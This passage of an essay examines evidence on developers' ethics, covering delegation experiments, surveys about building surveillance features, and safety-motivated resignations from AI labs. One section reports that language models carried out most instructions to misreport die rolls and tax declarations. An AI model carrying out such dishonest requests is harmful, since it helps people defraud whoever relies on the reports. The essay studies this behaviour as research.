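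Engineers with a datasheet mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily when working out the details. But Boyd wrote in the datasheet's section on ethical considerations that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to this use. Engineers who raised these two problems were therefore partly repeating what they had read. Datasheets are supposed to work this way, so this is fair evidence that they are useful. Better evidence of what engineers notice unprompted comes from those without a datasheet, and from the two problems that the datasheet left out.

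Even without a datasheet, the engineers had some encouragement to raise objections. Boyd asked them to consider "whether and how" to use the data, while developers at work are usually asked only how. The sessions also took place in July 2020, when the protests over the killing of George Floyd kept racism and policing in the news. Thinking aloud may also lead people to mention worries they would otherwise let pass, though some may still notice a problem and not mention it.

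Deciding what counted as noticing a problem also took judgement. Boyd counted a remark that face recognition is "scary", but not a mere mention of someone having used it for a questionable purpose. The screen recordings used to judge this also showed which engineers had a datasheet. With groups of 11 and 12, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 58 percentage points or more in the share who noticed a problem, so it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measure of how much datasheets help.

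Boyd also asked people what made them notice the issue, but they struggled to answer and talked instead about what they already knew about it. This fits Rest's view that people have poor access to their own reasoning. It is also a reason to doubt questionnaires that ask developers what would alert them to a problem.

### Telling a machine to cheat

Skill matters much less in an experiment where the honest action is to report a number correctly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people in the United States for reporting ten die rolls, at one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Participants did not need to be engineers, and the sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. But they instructed machines in ways that resemble different kinds of programming, and they earned real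 money from the result.

The first study randomly assigned 597 people to one of four ways of reporting die rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves. Another wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". A third chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine, which showed honest reports, occasional cheating or a six every time. The fourth set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and the results were very similar.

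| Way of reporting | Honest | Honest if everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls in person | 95% | almost 0% |
| Writing a rule for each roll | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Choosing training examples | about 50% | 33% |
| Setting a goal on the dial | about 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who gives a machine the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie. If she gives it a goal or a set of examples instead, she can let it misreport the roll and tell herself that she never asked for that.

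The last column, which is calculated from the number of options, is a reason for some caution. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so random choices would produce a rate of about 15%. But random choices can't explain most of the drop. About three quarters of the people who wrote rules got all six right, which is nearly impossible by luck. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, many of those who moved the dial away from accuracy must have been people who would have written honest rules.

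It is less clear that they all meant to cheat. Someone may see a scale from accuracy to profit and choose the middle as a sensible compromise, without thinking of it as a lie. The researchers got similar results with different labels and when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, but the dial still had a middle setting. A version with only the two end positions would help to distinguish people who were tempted to cheat from those who wanted a compromise. In practice the distinction may matter little, since an engineer who sets a pricing system halfway between honesty and profit has still built a system that is sometimes dishonest.

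The stakes were real but tiny. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so even reporting a six every time earned only 25 cents extra. The rolls also appeared on a computer screen, which tends to make people more honest than rolling a die in private. However, Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which behaviour in such tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Few scenario questionnaires for practitioners have evidence of this kind.

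*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better rather than worse when a group faced a shared risk. The effect of delegation depends on the task and on the kind of instruction the machine accepts.

### From writing code to asking for it

Most scenarios for practitioners describe an explicit act, such as writing software to cheat an emissions test. In the die-roll study, people were least willing to cheat through a machine when they had to specify the cheating explicitly. A developer could sincerely refuse to write the cheat software, then train a model to pass the test by any means and not look closely at how it does so. A factorial survey could compare these two cases by varying whether the manager asks for a specific cheat or only sets a target that the team can't reach honestly.

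Instructions in ordinary language fall somewhere between rules and goals. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. An instruction can be vague enough that its author and a reader disagree about whether it is honest. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

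The machine agents carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating on die rolls, and about 60% in a similar experiment on declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, although refusing cost them money. The language models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. Forbidding the specific form of cheating at the end of the instructions was the most effective way to prevent it, while a general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect on most of the models.

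Researchers who use questionnaires to ask developers whether they would write harmful code assume that a harmful request has to be carried out by a person who might refuse. If a manager can give the request to a machine that complies, the developer's willingness to refuse no longer protects anyone. What people ask the machine to do, and whether they check its output, then matters more.

Researchers could study this by combining the freelancers' cover story with the die-roll design. They would hire developers to direct a coding agent that builds a sign-up page, and pay them a bonus for each new subscriber. Half the developers would have to specify every element of the page, while the others would give the agent only a target. The researchers would record whether each developer asked for a pre-ticked consent box, whether the agent added one without being asked, and whether the developer removed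 it before delivering the page. To rule out lack of skill as an explanation, they could then ask the developers to find and remove the box, which should take a competent developer less than a minute.

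## What developers report doing at work

Developers sometimes risk their careers by behaving well at work, whereas participants in these experiments did not. Researchers mostly have to rely on what developers say about it afterwards. These accounts are usually better evidence than people's predictions of what they would do, although people misremember events and leave out details that make them look bad. Surveys about work can also ask for predictions, and news reports don't always distinguish the two.

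### The 74% who would build it

Three quarters of software developers would build a feature that restricts certain human freedoms, according to the trade publication IT Brew. The figure comes from a survey that Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) describe in *A New Digital Divide?*. They had a polling firm question 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley by smartphone in mid-2024.

Respondents were asked what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, such as a request for "a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens". In response, 74% said they would still implement the feature, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

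IT Brew's summary leaves out the pressure and describes a feature that could be used for surveillance as one that "surveils citizens". The original wording covers many ordinary security features, such as a log of who opened which file. Even if everyone answered truthfully, the 74% could include developers who would build such a log but never help the police track protesters, as well as developers who would do both. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

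Each group also includes people who would react very differently. Telling a manager about a problem is much easier than refusing to do the work, so the share who would refuse could be far below 26%. Some of the 74% might also object before building the feature. Over half of the social media employees chose the answer "I would do it without significant objection", so there was probably another answer for people who would object and then do it.

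Few respondents would falsely say they would give in, so social desirability bias is unlikely to have inflated the 74%. If anything, people underestimate how often they will obey, as the obedience experiment showed. But Miklian and Hoelscher go too far when they write that refusing tasks and whistleblowing are rare, because they base this on a hypothetical question. They also asked respondents whether an employer had ever put them under this kind of pressure, and how they had responded. Those answers would be much better evidence, but the paper doesn't report them.

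Over half of the developers reported that they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This concerns past projects, but regret is hard to interpret as a measure of conduct. A developer may have no regrets because she refuses every harmful project or because she never thinks about social impact. Someone who regrets a project may have had no reason to expect harm when she worked on it.

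Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, got nearly the opposite result in its 2018 developer survey. It asked tens of thousands of developers what they would do if asked to write code for a purpose they considered "extremely unethical". About 59% said they would not write it, 37% said it depended on what it was, and only 5% said they would.

This difference doesn't show that developers became less scrupulous in six years, because the two questions differ. The 2018 question asks respondents to assume they find the purpose extremely unethical, so answering "yes" means admitting they would do something they consider seriously wrong. In the Oslo question, respondents judge for themselves how bad the feature is. Even if everyone who answered "it depends" in 2018 would have built the surveillance feature, the total would be just over 40%, so the pressure, the milder example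 or the different sample must account for the rest of the difference.

Another poll, on the anonymous app Blind, was about a specific customer, law enforcement, but no specific harm. According to FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use*, slightly more than half of the Microsoft, Google and Amazon employees who answered were willing to create AI software for law enforcement. A developer could consistently answer no in the Stack Overflow survey and yes in the other two.

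### Where computing students applied

The job-search survey by Abdalla and colleagues compares students' stated concerns with something they had done. Students first ranked six factors by how much they mattered in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. But a ranking can fail to show that a student would refuse certain jobs outright. A student who would never work for an arms manufacturer, but otherwise chooses jobs by salary, could truthfully put pay first and ethics last.

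Sixty-five percent of the students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The survey tested for conflicts between students' applications and their concerns about five ethical issues, rather than asking them to list employers they would avoid. For example, a student who worried about military use but had applied to Amazon would read about a relevant case and say whether she had known about it.

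Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% had some awareness of the examples. The others were unaware of them, so they had not knowingly acted against their values. Among students who had a concern and had applied to a company connected with it, 55% said they were now less likely to apply there. This is another stated choice, made just after a survey pointed out a contradiction, so the 55% figure may overstate how many changed their plans.

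Among students who would not change their decision, about a fifth said that salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. A similar share wanted to do more research or said that it depended on the role, and another fifth said that such practices were unavoidable or offered some other moral argument. Those worried about military use often distinguished between teams, and one wrote, "If either directly developed arms I would feel differently". Those worried about mental health tended to hold users or lawmakers responsible.

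When students discussed money, Canadians more often described desperation, and one said they would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. A scored quiz would give students with either motive the same low mark for applying, though it is easier to criticise someone for choosing a higher salary over a lower one than for choosing a salary over none.

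Not all of these reasons are excuses, because a student's responsibility does depend on whether she would work on drones or on payroll software. But the students gave their reasons after they were confronted in the survey, and people have poor access to how they reach decisions, as Rest argued. Some may have applied without thinking about ethics, and found a justification when asked for one.

An application is also a fairly weak test of values, because it takes little effort and commits the student to nothing. One student said they would still apply to a company that provides cloud services to the military, but would consider those services when deciding whether to accept a job. Recording which offers students turned down would be more informative, although many students would have no offers.

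The students thought that other people in computing cared less than they did. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought that others in their field were. They may have underestimated their peers, or students who volunteer for such a survey may care more than most, and their low opinion of the field could be accurate. Either way, a student who expects no support from colleagues has less reason to speak up once she has a job.

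### What engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked people working in software whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to contribute to, and what they did about those concerns. They received 115 survey responses from people with a median of 15 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They looked for people with concerns, partly through channels devoted to software ethics, so they warn that their results don't show how common any concern is.

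The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Some concerns threatened the employer's plans much more than others. One engineer noticed a problem in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated thoroughly because of several recent high-profile accidents. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He saw no point in raising this, since only closing the company would resolve it.

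Between these extremes, the response to a concern depended heavily on who heard it. A consultant working on insurance software had to round down the coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people certain types of insurance. He suggested that the software flag borderline cases for a further check. The client replied that she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

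If he had answered a survey at the start, he might reasonably have said he would not refuse, because he expected his suggestion to solve the problem. Most scenarios describe a single decision, but he made several, and each depended on how other people had reacted to the last one. In a better questionnaire, respondents who choose to raise a concern would read that the manager has dismissed it, and then say what they would do next.

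Engineers who resisted often did so in ways that nobody would have recognised as ethical. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from their accounts.

| What the engineer did | What the employer probably saw |
|---|---|
| Deliberately built a poor system for bypassing spam filters | Bad work |
| Persuaded managers not to identify people by their faces, on the grounds that the team was understaffed | A practical objection |
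| Moved to another project | A routine reassignment |
| Ignored a job advert | Nothing |
| Told a manager to fire him because he would not rush out an update to hospital software | An ethical refusal |

Company records would therefore miss most of these acts. A forced choice between building the feature and refusing would miss them too, since someone who only pretends to do a task has no option to tick. The understaffing argument is particularly easy to overlook. The researcher who made it was worried about surveillance and bias, and got the team to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

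Money limited what many engineers felt able to do. One had recently received life insurance money after a parent's death and no longer needed the salary. Others had savings, few debts or parents who had promised to help, while those with families to support said they had less choice. Immigrants on visas tied to their jobs could have even more to lose. One interviewee explained that Indians on the American H-1B visa who lose their jobs must find new ones quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

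Seniority and a wide choice of other projects also made it easier for one engineer to get reassigned. Consultants had less freedom because an unhappy client might not hire them again. After one person raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told them that the sector was small and that their career in it was "pretty much over". Some engineers found it harder to object to a friendly boss than to a distant one.

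Scenarios usually leave respondents to guess the developer's savings and visa status, which also affect what people do at work. An engineer who resigns after an inheritance may care no more about the issue than a colleague who complies to stay in the country, so people's actions at work are not a pure measure of their ethics. A factorial survey could estimate how much these circumstances matter by varying whether the developer in the scenario has a year's savings or a visa that depends on her job.

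Quitting or turning down work didn't always stop the project. One client cancelled the work after a contractor resigned. In another case, the company hired someone else, and the person who had turned down the contract thought it might have been better to accept it and do a bad job.

### How often employers ask

Two newer surveys reached larger groups, though neither gives a refusal rate. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through a website that pays participants. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Depending on how the other 36 would have answered, the share of the whole sample could be between 31% and 48%.

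The survey didn't ask those 68 people whether they had done the work. Their answers would have given a refusal rate among people who had faced a real request, which neither the Oslo survey nor the 2018 question provides. If 38% of practitioners have faced such a request, researchers would need about 530 respondents to find 200 who had, enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about 7 percentage points. Researchers should also include quieter forms of resistance among the answers, so that they don't count a developer who stalled until the project was dropped as having complied.

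Olson and colleagues did ask about speaking up. They put these questions to the 123 practitioners who saw ethical issues in their employer's software:

| Question | "Rarely" or "never" |
|---|---|
| Were you able to intervene? | 30 of 121 (25%) |
| Did you give your views to more senior colleagues? | 23 of 122 (19%) |
| Did your views influence the final product? | 31 of 116 (27%) |

These figures are more encouraging than the interviews by Widder and colleagues, probably in part because the issues were milder. Respondents chose from a broad list of ethical issues, and they often described privacy problems and poor accessibility for disabled users. Telling a manager that an app doesn't work with a screen reader takes much less courage than telling a payday lender that its business is wrong. Answers such as "rarely" also have no fixed meaning, and someone who notices few problems has few occasions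 to raise them.

People who gave their views more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. Speaking up may increase influence, but people probably also speak up more where managers listen. If that explains most of the correlation, telling developers elsewhere to raise more concerns would achieve little.

Women reported giving their views to senior colleagues more often than men did, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that their views had influenced the final product. Both differences may reflect where people live. More than half of the sample were white men from the Global North (62 people) or Black women from the Global South (61), so the survey can't separate the effects of gender, race and country from each other or from national differences in how people present themselves in surveys.

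Twenty-two respondents said that their employer put release dates first when planning new features, and 14 of them said that this interfered with how teams handled ethical issues. The group is small, but its answers support using a deadline as the source of pressure in scenarios such as the Waymo item.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, asked about routine work instead of confrontations. Their 414 participants came from 43 countries, and 307 had experience developing AI. The consent form mentioned AI practices but not ethics, which should have reduced self-selection by people who care about ethics.

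Participants reported that responsibilities varied by role. Managers set guidelines and organised training, and often led risk assessments along with requirements analysts. Developers evaluated their models' outputs and sought more representative data, while testers looked for problems that affect vulnerable users. Security and privacy staff mostly relied on traditional measures such as encryption. Researchers who use a scenario to ask everyone what they would do about a biased model ignore these roles. A developer who says she would pass the problem to the team that handles risk assessments may be following a sensible procedure rather than avoiding responsibility.

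Some participants may have described good practice instead of what they do, like the freelancers who said they would store passwords securely but hadn't. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking specific questions, such as when a developer last compared a model's error rates for men and women, what the difference was, and what the developer changed in response. Someone who has never made such a comparison would find these questions harder to answer convincingly, and an employer could check the answers against its records.

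### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate under the pressure of competition. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI, and he left the industry.

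Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but are caught in a race. In Rest's terms, he accuses OpenAI's staff mainly of failing to notice the problem, and Anthropic's of failing to give it priority. Both groups might still pass a scenario test of ethical judgement.

Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before the first of his equity was due to vest (*Scoop*, 2026). He could have waited and then said the same things, so his resignation is much stronger evidence of his priorities than any questionnaire answer could be. It doesn't show that he was right about the risks, because someone can give up a great deal of money for a mistaken belief.

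Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as intended), largely agreed with Coxon in the best-known reply from within the company. He wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff take the danger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

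David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company a few weeks later, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't contradict him, since practices can improve and still fall behind what more capable systems require. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports a similar point from Robinson, who wrote that finding problems by trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and that these are growing as systems become more capable.

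Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. A researcher who surveyed its staff after his sixth report would have counted him among those who stayed. The same would be true of most people who eventually resign, so a one-time survey is a poor way to distinguish employees who act on their concerns from those who don't.

### Why resignations give no rate

Such cases show that some practitioners will give up money or a senior position over an ethical concern, but not how many would. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many people at these companies believed their work was seriously wrong. Two resignations would be a rate of 10% if 20 people believed this, but 0.1% if 2,000 did.

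The number of resignations is uncertain too, because journalists mostly cover people who explain themselves in public. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023. This count leaves out people who find another job and say nothing, as several of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues did. But some people who cite safety when they leave may also have had other reasons.

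Open letters reach far more people but involve less sacrifice. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so a junior employee who added her name probably took little risk. Her signature shows that she was willing to state a view in public, but it is weaker evidence that she would refuse an assignment.

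The consequences of resisting also change over time. Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, argues that protests by tech workers have succeeded less often as companies have retaliated more and signed contracts that worker pressure cannot cancel. A refusal rate that was accurate in 2018 might therefore be too high today.

### Staying as an ethical choice

A questionnaire should not score resigning as the ethical answer and staying as an ethical failure. Hubinger, for example, agreed with Coxon about the danger and said so publicly, but continued to work at Anthropic.

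They may have chosen differently partly because they did different jobs. Coxon's research helped make models more capable, so his departure removed some of the work he considered dangerous. Hubinger leads research meant to make models safer, and leaving could set that research back. Two people with the same values and the same estimate of the risk could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

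Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagrees about people in Hubinger's position. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The disagreement depends largely on whether their replacements would be less careful, and on whether careful employees change what a company does or mainly make it look responsible. Both are hard to establish.

The students who applied to companies they had doubts about also argued that someone else would do the job. Sometimes this is true and relevant, as it was for the engineer who refused a contract that then went to another developer. But the argument is also convenient, because it lets a person keep her salary and she rarely has to find out whether it was true. If a survey asks only whether she stayed, researchers can't tell whether she weighed the argument carefully or accepted it because it was convenient.

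Researchers could learn more by asking practitioners who stay what they have changed at the company and what would make them leave. A useful answer would be specific enough to check. For example, a practitioner might say she would leave if the company released a model that had failed a particular safety test. If the company released such a model, the researchers could find out whether she had left.
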